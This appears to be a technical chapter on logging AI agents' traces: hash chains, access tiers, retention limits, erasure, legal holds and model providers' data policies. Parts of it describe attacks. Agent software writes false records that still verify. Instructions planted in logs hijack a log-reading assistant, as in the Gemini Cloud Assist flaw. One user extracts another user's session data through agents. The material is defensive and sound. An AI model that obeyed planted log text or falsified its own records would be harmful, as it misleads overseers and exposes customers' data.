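A hash chain can verify even if its records were false when they were written. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to the coding agent aider, then modified aider's software to write false records. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the software had computed the hashes from the false records.

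Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model's reply contains several, SWE-agent rejects it and records neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, Dai and colleagues found missing tool calls in the records of 19 of 28 runs, for this or a similar reason. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

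Zhao proves that stronger hashing cannot solve this. Suppose the shop claims that its agent never refunds more than €200, and the log shows 40 refunds below that limit. The agent may have made only those 40 refunds, or it may have made another for €500 and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so no check of the log alone can confirm the claim. But one genuine record of a €500 refund would disprove it.

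To test for missing records, an auditor needs a second record that the agent's software does not write. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed and chained log lists three e-mails, while the company's mail server shows four. The mismatch alone cannot show whether the agent sent the fourth without logging it, somebody removed the entry, or a person used the same account. For refunds, the shop can compare its log with the payment company's statement. A refund that appears only on the statement suggests that the log is missing an entry, while one that appears only in the log may be made up.

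Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison by recording the traffic between the agent's software and the model separately. In one set of runs, whose rules they had fixed beforehand, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. Reading the agent's record alone worked much less well. In another set, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed 49% of the alterations this way, and a majority of human readers noticed 37%.

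A second full record would give thieves another copy of every conversation. The shop could avoid this by having its gateway store only commitments. The agent's software would send the salt with each message, and the gateway would compute the commitment, save it and discard the text. An auditor could then compare the gateway's list with the commitments in the log, even after the shop had deleted the messages and salts. But if the agent can reach a model or tool without going through the gateway, an action could be missing from both the list and the log.

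## Access tiers and a separate store for the most sensitive traces

A tamper-evident log exposes changes to a trace but doesn't limit who can read it. The simplest arrangement is a single searchable store that every engineer can log in to. Engineers can then investigate any fault immediately, but a thief needs only one engineer's password to read everything.

The risk grows with the number of accounts. Suppose criminals have a 1% chance each year of taking over any given account, independently of the others. If 40 accounts can read every trace, the chance of losing at least one of them in a year is

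1 − 0.99^40 = 33%.

With three accounts, it is 3%.

With a single store, honest employees can also see more than they should. The UK Home Office warns its developers that logging personal data can expose it to people who can access the log platform but have no legal right to see the data. FINOS lists the same threat in its catalogue of cloud controls. If a sensitive value enters a log unmasked, everyone who can read the log can see it, and every *sink* (a system to which the log store forwards entries) can receive it.

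### Who reads traces

Most readers need only a small part of a trace. Engineers on call want to know which step is slow or failing. Support staff can usually find out where a customer's money is from the shop's order system, without a trace. Developers, and reviewers who rate a sample of conversations, need to see what the agent read and decided, but seldom whose order it was.

The monitoring service's own staff may also look at the shop's traces, for example when the shop reports that a search isn't working. The reader may also be a language model. Security products such as Microsoft Security Copilot, mentioned in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), use one to summarise logs for an analyst.

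Only somebody investigating an attack or a serious error regularly needs the original text, and then only for a few cases.

### Building three tiers

The shop can start with a tier for daily operations that is open to every engineer and contains only metadata and a case number. This tier can leave out the pseudonyms, because an engineer can fix a slow lookup without knowing which refunds concern the same customer.

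For debugging, the shop adds a tier containing the conversation text, in which its software has replaced identifiers with pseudonyms and masked health details. The shop still needs to limit who can read this tier, because the software misses some names and a developer may recognise a customer from her story.

The original messages, tool results and raw reasoning go into a restricted store. If that store has its own administrators, logins and keys, a thief who takes over an administrator's account on the main log store gets only pseudonymised text. The shop could instead keep everything together and hide the sensitive parts from most users. AWS's log service, for example, can mask sensitive values and use permissions to keep them from the wider developer team. This is much easier to set up and prevents casual reading, but a single wrong permission or stolen administrator account can reveal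 the values.

A small shop might set the following rules.

| | Metadata tier | Pseudonymised tier | Restricted store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | All engineers, the monitoring service's staff | The refund agent's developers, reviewers | Three named investigators |
| Permitted purposes | Finding slow or failing steps, tracking costs | Debugging a reported fault, rating a sample | Investigating a suspected attack, a serious error or a legal dispute |
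| Approval | Comes with the job | An open ticket or an assigned sample | A second person from outside the investigator's team |
| Time limit on access | Until the person changes jobs | Five working days | Four hours, for one case |
| Credentials | Ordinary work login | A separate role that the person has to switch to | A separate account, used for nothing else |

Criminals often steal passwords through e-mail and web browsing, so a separate restricted account that the investigator never uses for e-mail gives them fewer chances. Access can be limited to one case because each case has its own data key, and the key service can unwrap that key while refusing to unwrap the others.

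### The disputed refund

Ines Vogel writes that her €79 refund never arrived. A support worker checks the order system, sees that the shop has not refunded her, and opens a ticket with the case number. The engineer on call looks at the metadata and finds six steps, all marked successful.

A developer uses the ticket to open the pseudonymised trace. The tokens show that the lookup returned two customers and that the money went to customer_c07 instead of the customer who had asked for it. Without seeing a name, the developer can now add a check that blocks any refund to somebody other than the person who asked.

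The record for customer_c07 contained a delivery note, which the software removed because such notes often include door codes. The note was 400 characters, which is long for a delivery note and still unexplained. Jonas Vogel, or someone using his account, could have written instructions in it for the agent to follow. The restricted store has the original because a lookup that returns two customers triggers a full recording.

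Normally, an investigator would ask for record 3 of this case and explain why, and a second approver would agree or refuse. The approver can decide from the pseudonymised version without reading the note. But it is now 18:40, and the usual approver has gone home. The shop first pauses the agent's refunds, which requires no access to traces. If the note contained instructions, however, the agent might also have sent customers' addresses to an outsider, and the shop should not wait until Monday to find out.

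The investigator therefore uses emergency access. The software asks for a reason, opens record 3 for one hour and immediately alerts a second approver on the weekend rota, who has 30 minutes to confirm. If the approver doesn't confirm in time, the access ends. The note contains directions to a side entrance, so the model had simply picked the wrong Vogel.

The shop then has this record of who looked.

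| Time | Reader | What they opened | Reason | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 16:10 | Engineer on call | Metadata of the case | Refund reported missing | Standing permission |
| Friday 16:35 | Developer | Pseudonymised trace | Same ticket | Open ticket |
| Friday 18:42 | Investigator | Original of record 3 | Possible instructions in a delivery note | Emergency access, confirmed at 19:05 |
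| Monday 09:30 | Data protection officer | This record | Review of Friday's emergency access | Standing duty |

The officer should judge the decision by what the investigator knew on Friday evening. If people expect to get in trouble whenever a suspicion proves wrong, they will hesitate to act even on well-founded ones.

Investigators must not be able to edit the access log. FINOS requires companies to send the access log of a sensitive audit-log store to a separate, secure store, and the shop can also add a hash chain. Entries should contain case numbers rather than names, because a search for "Ines Vogel" in the access log would otherwise show that she is in a dispute.

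### Microsoft Purview

Microsoft separates metadata from text in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. When somebody uses an agent, the software writes an audit event to Purview, Microsoft's compliance system. The event contains the date and time, the organisation, the IDs of the user and the resources involved, and a transcript thread ID, but not the conversation, which Microsoft stores elsewhere. Compliance managers can read the conversation through another Purview tool, Data Security Posture Management for AI, which uses the event to find it and also lists links to the resources the agent opened.

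An administrator can therefore count conversations, or check whether an employee used a certain agent, without reading what anyone wrote. But the events identify the user, so they still show who consulted the agent for personnel complaints and when. *Template*, a model form for recording agents' decisions under Purview, partly solves this by replacing the user ID with a hash. It lists the sensitivity labels of the material the agent encountered, but not the material itself. It also includes a short summary of each request, which should contain as little personal data as possible, and someone has to check that the summaries leave it out.

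A transcript ID doesn't guarantee that the transcript exists. According to Microsoft, the compliance tool "attempts to retrieve" the text, and some channels are excluded from logging. An administrator can also set the retention period for chat text to zero days. The first critical failure listed in *Control 1.7 — Troubleshooting*, a guide for financial firms, is that an auditor asks for prompts and responses and the firm has only the metadata. A company that stores metadata and text separately should regularly check that it can open a test conversation from its audit event.

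### Controls graded by sensitivity

FINOS grades its cloud controls with the Traffic Light Protocol, a scheme that security teams use to mark how widely they may share information. The labels run from clear, for public information, through green and amber to red, the most restricted. FINOS's *Log All Access and Changes* applies them to the record of who did what:

| Attempted action | Labels at which the service must log who tried, when and with what result |
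|---|---|
| Administrative access or a change of settings | Clear, green, amber, red |
| Changing data | Amber, red |
| Reading data | Red |

FINOS also requires restricted log fields to stay masked for unauthorised users at amber and red.

The grading saves work, since logging every read of a busy store produces a lot of entries, but it suits agents' traces less well. FINOS requires a reviewable trace of each agent action, with its inputs and rationale, at all four labels. Under the general rule, a company that labels its traces amber could store the reasoning behind every refund and keep no record of who read it. FINOS's preview version of the controls for cloud file storage is stricter. It wants access logs in a separate store at amber as well as red, and gives that store the highest classification. The shop should label its restricted store red. It would also be wise to log reads of the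 pseudonymised tier, which has more readers and may still contain names that the filter missed.

### When AI companies' staff may read conversations

The shop's rules cover only its own employees. If it rents a model, the provider may keep a copy of the conversations, and the provider's rules determine who can read that copy.

By default, Anthropic employees cannot read chats from personal accounts, with two exceptions. A user may share a conversation when giving feedback, or designated members of the Trust & Safety team may need to read one to enforce the usage policy. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes further access for users who let the company train on their chats. Software separates each chat from the user's ID before any review, and only a few people involved in training have access. This resembles the shop's pseudonymised tier. Removing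 the ID doesn't remove a name that the user typed, so Anthropic also promises to filter or obscure sensitive data.

OpenAI allows access to content from personal accounts for more purposes. Authorised staff may read it to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, fix product problems, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve OpenAI's models. Outside service providers may read it for the same reasons. OpenAI limits access to people who need it for their work, trains them in privacy and logs every access.

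Business customers had long been able to avoid most of this through zero data retention. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' storage for its most capable models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets rules much like those of a restricted store. No employee can read the conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags something, and these reviewers cannot suppress or change the log of their access. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and "access transparency audit logs". Without such logs, outsiders have to take a company's word for how often its staff read their data.

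Many regulated firms still objected, and both companies then designed systems in which their staff don't need to read the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed one in August. Software looks for patterns across a customer's requests, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. The customer can investigate the alert in its own systems and may choose to share the content. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

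Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* followed in September with a similar plan. The logs can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and alerts go to the customer's reviewers. Banks and law firms had asked for this because their rules limit who may see certain information, and their own staff are already cleared to see it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to staff the alert queue. A bank can do that, but a company with three investigators may find it hard to tell a stolen credential from a burst of legitimate use.

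Both plans stop curious or bribed employees from reading the conversations. But the AI company's software still has to decrypt them for scanning, so an intruder who finds a flaw in that software could still read them.

### How tiers fail

People often bypass tiers without meaning to. An investigator might save the original of record 3 to a laptop to show a colleague, or a developer might copy a raw trace into a test folder. Anyone with access to the laptop or folder can then read the trace without having access to the restricted store. Together AI's stolen samples were in a side store like these.

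To prevent this, FINOS requires companies to allow exports only to destinations inside their own trust perimeter, and to raise an alert when somebody reads logs in an unusual pattern that could mean theft. Neither control would stop a developer from copying one trace into an approved test folder. The shop can remove most of the reason to do this by generating tests from the pseudonymised tier, with invented names in place of the tokens. The test for the misdirected refund needs two customers with the same surname, but that surname can be invented.

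Emergency access can also become routine. If ordinary approval takes two days and emergency access takes a minute, people under pressure will use the emergency route for ordinary requests. The shop can check for this by counting how often each route is used. If 25 of the 30 openings in a month used the emergency route, either the agent is in serious trouble or the ordinary route is too slow. A stricter emergency rule would then only delay investigators. It would be better to have someone available to approve ordinary requests within an hour.

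These access controls slow investigations, and the delay can be serious during an attack. An investigator who has to request each case separately may need a day to see that twenty refunds contain the same planted sentence. When an attack is suspected, the second approver could approve a defined group of cases at once, such as every refund since noon in which the lookup returned two customers. The investigator would still have to ask again before opening any other cases. An approver who agrees to every request within seconds adds little protection, so the officer who reviews emergency access should also check a few ordinary approvals.

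The restricted store is the shop's most attractive target because it holds the original text and, by design, the most troublesome cases. The shop can at least keep it small. With 1,000 refunds a day, a store that keeps every full trace grows by 30,000 traces a month. If it keeps only the 1% sample and the 20 or so cases a day that fire a trigger, it grows by about 900. A thief would still learn a lot from those 900, including which customers have complained and which attacks the shop has noticed, so the key service's limit on requests should apply even to people with a valid login and an approval.

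### Agents that read logs

An agent can search thousands of traces faster than any investigator, but letting it read them is risky, partly because a log can contain instructions. Customers write part of every refund trace, and anybody can become a customer. Someone could send the shop an e-mail containing text that has no effect on the refund agent but is meant for the agent that later reads the log. This could let an outsider with no login influence an agent that has access to the traces. *Poisoning the Watchtower* notes that attackers deliberately write many of the fields in security logs, and that a model receives both evidence and instructions as plain text.

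Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) documents such a flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for running systems on its cloud. As SecurityWeek explains, an attacker could send a company a specially written request, which the company's software would log. When an employee asked the assistant to explain the log entry, it would follow the attacker's instructions and display a link to a phishing page. The flaw has since been fixed. An assistant that could also send emails or run commands might have done more harm.

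FINOS requires that text supplied by a user cannot create or split log entries. This stops an attacker from forging a record, but a model that reads the log could still follow an instruction inside a correctly formatted entry.

The other risk is that the agent may have access its user lacks. Suppose the shop lets a log assistant read all three tiers so that it can help everybody. An engineer with access only to metadata asks why case 311 failed, and the assistant answers that Ines Vogel has eczema and names the street she lives on. Telling the assistant to respect the tiers is weak protection. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested let one user extract data from another user's sessions, because nothing outside the model kept the sessions apart. In a repeat with GPT-5.5, they could not extract the data from one of the four, IronClaw, within their budget, so a better model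 may help. They succeeded with the other models they tried on IronClaw.

The shop should instead give the assistant the permissions of the person asking, for that question only. The trace store then rejects the engineer's request for the original text, whatever the model does. For the restricted store, the shop could run a separate assistant with no web access and only a search tool, which limits what a planted instruction could make it do. The access record should name both the assistant and the person who asked.

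The assistant also leaves its own trace, which contains everything it read. If it summarises ten cases from the restricted store and the shop logs the assistant's model calls as usual, the original text of all ten ends up in a store with looser rules. So the assistant's traces have to be kept in the restricted store too.

### Outside auditors

Auditors also need to read the logs, but giving them access is difficult because their job is to check the people who control it. FINOS argues that auditors and regulators should be able to verify records without privileged access to the company's systems. Logs that only the operator can produce or vouch for formally satisfy the EU's record-keeping rule but weaken its purpose.

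A permanent login to the restricted store would give the auditor independence, but it would also give criminals another account to steal, held at a firm whose security the shop doesn't control. Auditors also tend to keep copies of their evidence. A narrower arrangement should be enough for most audits. After anchoring the log, the shop gives the auditor the metadata and commitments for every refund. The auditor, not the shop, then picks cases at random and receives their pseudonymised text. If 2% of refunds go to the wrong person, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For a handful of cases, the auditor can read the originals on the shop's premises and check them against the commitments without taking anything away.

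Some questions require large amounts of the original text. If the auditor wants to know whether the agent refuses more refunds to customers with foreign names, pseudonyms hide the names needed for the comparison. The auditor could write a program that runs inside the shop's restricted store or in an enclave and returns only the refusal rate for each group. Other questions depend on the raw reasoning, as METR's study of agents' motives did, and reasoning is harder to reduce to a count. For these, the shop may have to let a named auditor into the restricted store for a few days, under the same approval, time limit and access record as its own investigators.

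## How long traces must and may be kept

What a thief can take from a trace store depends on how many traces arrive and how long each one stays. A store that receives *r* traces a day and deletes each after *T* days eventually holds

*N* = *r* · *T*

traces. Many stores use two periods, a short one for most traces and a long one for a share *p* of them:

*N* = *r* · [(1 − *p*) · *T*short + *p* · *T*long]

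LangSmith works this way. It deletes most traces after 14 days but moves some to a tier that lasts 400 days. As LangChain's *Why are my traces being automatically upgraded to extended retention?* explains, a trace moves if a person or a program adds feedback to it, if it matches an automation rule, or if somebody puts it in a queue for review. Suppose a company records 10,000 traces a day and 5% of them move:

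10,000 · 0.95 · 14 = 133,000

10,000 · 0.05 · 400 = 200,000

The 5% of traces kept for 400 days make up 60% of the full store. They build up slowly and are only about 10% of what is stored after a month, so a company that checks early will underestimate how much it will eventually hold. Cutting the short retention period from 14 days to 7 would shrink the full store by 20%, while cutting the long one from 400 days to 90 would shrink it by 47%.

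Automated feedback also counts, so if the company has a language model score every answer and attaches the scores as feedback, all its traces move to the long tier and the store grows to four million traces. Enterprise customers can change the 400-day retention period, according to LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* (2026).

Some other monitoring services keep a trace for longer once somebody has viewed it. Splunk deletes raw traces after 8 days, but keeps traces of interest for up to 13 months if somebody has viewed them. Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* lists a period of 15 or 30 days for indexed spans in its general tracing product, and the life of the account for viewed traces. If engineers open 20 new traces a day, Datadog will keep another 7,300 each year until the account closes. People mostly open traces because something went wrong, so the viewed traces are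 likely to include complaints, disputes and attacks.

### Legal minimums

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider of such a system to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both articles allow for a different period if other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, sets one.

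These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they would have begun, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A system that is on the market before its date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

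Unlike the refund agent, an agent that ranked the shop's job applicants would normally be high-risk. For most systems, Article 12 sets out what the log must make possible, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but doesn't list the fields. The hiring agent's log could probably record each application's number, the model version, the score and any human correction, and leave out the CV. But once something is in that log, the shop generally has to keep it for six months. Developers should therefore keep the legally required log separate from the debugging trace, or the six-month requirement may apply to both.

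Financial rules can require a firm to keep the text of messages. Under Article 16(7) of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm has to keep electronic communications about clients' orders for five years, or for up to seven if the regulator asks. If a client orders shares by chatting with a bank's agent, keeping only the metadata will not satisfy this rule. The bank can put the client's messages and the agent's replies in an archive for regulated communications, and delete the rest of the trace, such as the client's full portfolio, much sooner if no other rule covers it.

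### Storage limitation and erasure

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. Article 5(1)(e) allows a company to store personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require, so the company has to choose a limit and be able to defend it. Article 13 also requires it to tell people the period, or at least how it decides on one. A shop that finds nearly all its faults within a month will struggle to justify keeping every conversation for a year in case another fault turns up.

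Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased. If Ines Vogel asks, the shop normally has one month to act. It must erase data it no longer needs and, if she withdraws her consent, data it held only because she had consented. It may keep what EU or national law requires, and what it needs for a legal claim. If she asks while she is still disputing her €79 refund, the shop can keep the order numbers and tool results that show where the money went, but it has little reason to keep the mention of eczema, since nobody disputes why she returned the blanket.

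Jonas Vogel can also ask for erasure, because the lookup returned both customers and put his details in her trace. Destroying the key for the whole case would erase her evidence as well as his record, so the shop has to delete his record separately, including the copies in later model calls. The duty to erase also covers pseudonymised traces.

### Different limits for different fields

A legal minimum retention period and a duty to delete usually apply to different parts of a trace, so the shop can set a separate time limit for each part. It might choose the following limits.

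| Part of the refund trace | Deleted after | Reason for the period |
|---|---|---|
| Original text of the 1% sample | 14 days | Reviewers rate each week's sample in the following week |
| Original text of cases that fired a trigger | 120 days | Customers can commonly dispute card payments for about this long |
| Pseudonymised text of both groups, with health details masked | 12 months | Investigating attacks that come to light late |
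| Customer and order tokens, refund amount, exact date | 12 months | Finding customers who repeatedly claim small refunds |
| Month, tool names, status codes, model version, commitments | 24 months | Comparing versions of the agent, checking that the log is intact |

The shop's accounts also record the payment, and tax law usually requires the shop to keep those accounts for years. That doesn't justify keeping the trace that long, because the shop doesn't need the conversation for its accounts.

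The lookup for Ines Vogel's refund returned two customers, which fired a trigger, so her message and both customer records are deleted after 120 days. For the rest of the year, an investigator can still see that the money went to customer_c07. After that, only a record of a failed refund in a certain month remains, and nothing connects it to her.

With 1,000 refunds a day, of which 10 fall into the sample and 20 fire a trigger, the shop would hold the original text of

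10 · 14 + 20 · 120 = 2,540

refunds. Keeping the text of every refund for a year would bring this to 365,000. If the shop ran a high-risk system instead, it would make sure that the fields in its required log were among those it keeps for at least six months.

A trace and the data it refers to need matching retention limits. The trace may contain only a pointer to the customer's e-mail, so deleting the trace leaves the e-mail in the shop's mailbox. If the mailbox deletes the e-mail first, an investigator who follows the pointer finds nothing.

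LangChain says that LangSmith already keeps some metadata longer than the traces themselves, so its monitoring charts still work after a trace expires.

### Legal holds

A lawsuit can override these limits. A *legal hold* is an instruction to stop deleting data that may be evidence. Under US rules, a company generally has to preserve relevant data once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a court can penalise it if the data is lost.

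*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", so that the newspaper could look for copies of its articles in ChatGPT's answers. The order covered even conversations that users had deleted. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports OpenAI's objection that the order went too far and put users' privacy at risk. The order did not affect business customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, because OpenAI had stored nothing of theirs to preserve.

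The two sides later agreed to end the general duty as of 26 September 2025, and the judge signed their agreement on 9 October, according to TechRound. OpenAI still had to keep the data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue saving the outputs of certain agreed accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI (2025) described the remaining data as limited user data from April to September 2025, which only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

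In November 2025 Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more output logs, from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles. A company that keeps conversations for its own convenience may therefore have to give them to an opponent in court.

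A broad legal hold quickly makes a store of traces larger. Suppose the shop recorded all 1,000 daily refunds in full and deleted each trace after 14 days. It would have 14,000 traces at any time. If a court stopped all deletion for 136 days, the time between the May order and 26 September, the shop would have 150,000 by the end.

The shop can usually limit a legal hold if it can find the relevant traces. If Ines Vogel sues, the shop's software can suspend deletion for her case number only. The held text belongs in the restricted store, and someone should review the hold every few months, because holds tend to outlast the disputes that caused them. The shop also has to search for copies elsewhere, such as a trace that a developer saved as a test, because its lawyers will need to know about them.

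A foreign legal hold can conflict with the GDPR. The exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, so a US court order does not by itself allow a company to refuse a European customer's request for erasure. The company may rely on the exception for legal claims, but only for data the claim needs. That exception is much harder to apply to a hold on everyone's conversations than to a hold on one disputed refund.

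### What zero data retention covers

The shop's limits don't apply to its model provider. By default, OpenAI keeps the prompts that customers' programs send through its API, and the model's responses, for up to 30 days in logs it uses to detect abuse. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Some features also store data to work. The Responses API, for example, keeps each response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off.

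Zero data retention removes the customer's content from the abuse logs and makes OpenAI ignore any request to store a response. Customers have to apply for it, and it does not cover every feature. OpenAI still keeps uploaded files and saved conversations until somebody deletes them. For technical reasons, it also keeps a response generated in the background on disk for about ten minutes and can keep an encrypted, processed form of a prompt in a cache for up to 24 hours.

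OpenAI may withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models after notifying the customer in writing. Under an arrangement called Safety Retention, it may then keep content that its software flags, and its staff may read that content. Under another, called Private Retention, it stores content in encrypted logs that its staff do not review unless the law requires it. The terms for these arrangements set no fixed limit on how long OpenAI may keep flagged content.

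Anthropic's retention periods are similar for ordinary content but more specific for flagged content. In *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic promises to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Its developer documentation, *API and data retention*, instead describes conversations as not retained by default, except with its most capable models. A customer should plan for 30 days unless its contract specifies otherwise.

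If Anthropic's software flags a conversation as a breach of its rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. Even when a customer has a zero data retention agreement, Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years, and it retains the results of its safety classifiers. Feedback also extends storage, as it does in LangSmith. If an employee rates one of Claude's answers, Anthropic keeps the related data for five years.

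| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API content | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; saved responses at least 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Flagged content | No fixed limit | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years |
| Features outside zero retention | Files and saved conversations: until deleted | Files and transcripts of agents that Anthropic hosts: until deleted; batches of requests: 29 days; code-running containers: up to 30 days |
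| Most capable models | Zero retention available, but OpenAI can withdraw it from a customer | At least 30 days, unless the customer qualifies for an exception |

A developer can accidentally use features that the zero-retention agreement does not cover, because Anthropic does not block them. If the shop's agent starts uploading files, the requests succeed and Anthropic stores the files. Anthropic's arrangement for US health data is safer against this mistake, because most uncovered features return an error. The shop could get the same protection by having its own gateway reject requests that use any feature outside the agreement.

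The exception for Anthropic's most capable models is changing. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and offers eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models for a limited time. These customers are meant to move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). When this system detects a possible threat in a customer's stored conversations, it creates a report without prompts or responses for the customer's security team. Anthropic now calls its older zero data retention arrangement "Legacy ZDR".

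Under the new arrangement, the customer has to keep a copy of the conversations instead of Anthropic. A company that used to have no stored conversations now has to protect a store of them in its own cloud account. Even a genuine zero-retention agreement covers only what the provider stores, and the Dragos study found prompts leaking from services that customers had told not to keep them.

### Copies that outlive the original

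A message is gone only when its last copy is gone. If copy *i* lasts *L*ᵢ days, the message lasts

*L* = max(*L*₁, *L*₂, ..., *L*ₖ)

days, whatever limit the shop has set for its trace store. Suppose the shop deletes a trace after 14 days but makes a nightly backup and keeps each backup for 90 days. The last backup to include the trace expires on about day 104. If the monitoring service has moved its own copy to the 400-day tier, the message lasts 400 days. If a developer has also saved it as a test, it has no end date.

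Some storage systems keep deleted data so that people can undo mistakes. In a *versioned* storage bucket, deleting a file hides it behind a marker and leaves the earlier version in place. Langfuse, which companies can run on their own servers, issues only the ordinary delete command and warns them to remove old versions and markers by hand or with a separate rule. Langfuse also needs permission to delete files from each bucket. An administrator who has granted only read and write access may assume that traces are expiring when their files are still there.

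Restoring a backup can bring back traces that the shop has deleted. The shop should keep a list of deleted case numbers outside the backups and repeat those deletions after every restore. Destroying the traces' encryption keys avoids much of this work, as long as the same backups don't contain copies of the keys.

Test sets built from traces complicate deletion because they are meant to be kept. LangChain warns that inputs and outputs added to a LangSmith dataset "will never be deleted" automatically, and it recommends datasets to users who want to collect data. Langfuse can link a test to a trace instead of copying it. Deleting the trace then protects the customer whose data it held, but breaks the test. Tests that use invented customers avoid both problems.

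Suppliers set their own retention periods. When Anthropic exports an agent's spans to a monitoring service, or a model hosted by OpenAI sends data to an outside tool, the recipient's retention limits apply to that data. Coding agents add another copy. Anthropic's developer documentation gives a default retention period of six years for transcripts of local Claude Code sessions that a company collects through the Compliance API, unless the company has set a shorter period or has zero retention for those sessions.

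Article 19 of the GDPR (unrelated to Article 19 of the AI Act) requires a company that erases someone's data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The shop therefore needs a list of where each kind of trace goes. It should record each supplier's retention limit next to its own, because a notice telling customers that their conversations are kept for 14 days is wrong if the model provider keeps them for 30.

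### Testing deletion with planted records

The shop can test whether deletion works by planting a record and searching for it after the deadline. It invents a customer who asks the agent for a refund, using a phrase that appears nowhere else, such as "the lighthouse blanket from Marstrand". It runs several of these refunds, each with its own phrase, and sends them along different routes.

| Planted refund | What should happen |
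|---|---|
| Ordinary case in the 1% sample | Original text gone after 14 days |
| Case with user feedback | Gone from the monitoring service when its longer limit ends |
| Case that a developer saves as a test | Gone from the test set by the date the shop has chosen |
| Case whose customer asks for erasure | Gone within a month, apart from what the law allows the shop to keep |
| Case under a legal hold | Still there |

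The testers should search for the phrase on the first day as well as after the deadline. If they can't find it while the trace is certainly there, a failed search two weeks later doesn't show that the trace was deleted. They also need to look for encoded forms, and for rewordings such as "blanket bought in a Swedish harbour town", because models paraphrase what they read. Searching only the trace store would miss the copies that matter most, so the testers also have to restore an old backup on an isolated machine, list old versions in storage buckets, and check test folders and the laptops of developers who handled the case.

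When a supplier stores the traces, the shop can search only what the supplier's website or API shows. LangChain promises that nobody, including its own support staff, can recover a trace after LangSmith deletes it. A customer can confirm that the trace no longer appears on the screen, but not that LangChain has erased it from its disks. The shop could include a canary credential in the planted refund and watch for its use after the deadline. Any use would show that a copy had escaped or survived, but a lack of use would not prove deletion. For what it cannot check itself, the shop depends on the contract and on outside audits of the supplier.

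### Attacks that come to light late

The best argument for long retention is that people often discover attacks months after they begin. The intruders at the model providers in the Dragos study went unnoticed for months. A patient attacker can also divide the work into steps that look harmless one at a time. Anthropic's example is an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different prompts in the hope that one gets past a model's safeguards. Pogorelec, citing Anthropic's September threat report, describes an operation against about 50 organisations that used an AI agent to give attack tasks to other agents and keep stolen credentials from one session to the next. If the shop deletes its traces of the early steps after two weeks, nobody can connect them to the later ones.

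Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations with its most capable models for 30 days and flagged ones for up to two years. This works if the software flags at least one suspicious step within the 30 days. If every step looks innocent until somebody learns what to look for, the conversations may already have been deleted.

The shop can prepare for that case with its random sample. Suppose an attacker has worked out how to get small refunds with a planted sentence, and takes three a day for 200 days without firing a trigger. By the time somebody notices, there have been 600. If the shop keeps its 1% sample for 14 days, only 42 of the fraudulent refunds fall within that period, and the chance that it still has the text of at least one is

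1 − 0.99^42 = 34%.

If it keeps the pseudonymised sample for 12 months, all 600 fall within the period:

1 − 0.99^600 = 99.8%.

The longer period adds about 3,500 pseudonymised conversations to the store.

From one example, the investigator can learn how the attack works, but not which other refunds were part of it. Before deleting the text, the shop could store a search token, computed with a secret search key, for every sentence a customer writes, as it can for chosen phrases in encrypted traces. The investigator could then search a year of refunds for the planted sentence, but would miss an attacker who changes a word each time. The tokens preserve some of what the shop meant to delete, because anyone with the key could test whether Ines Vogel had written "I have eczema". The shop should use a new key each month, keep the keys in the restricted store and destroy each one after a year.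 If it rarely sees such attacks, it may be better off without the tokens.

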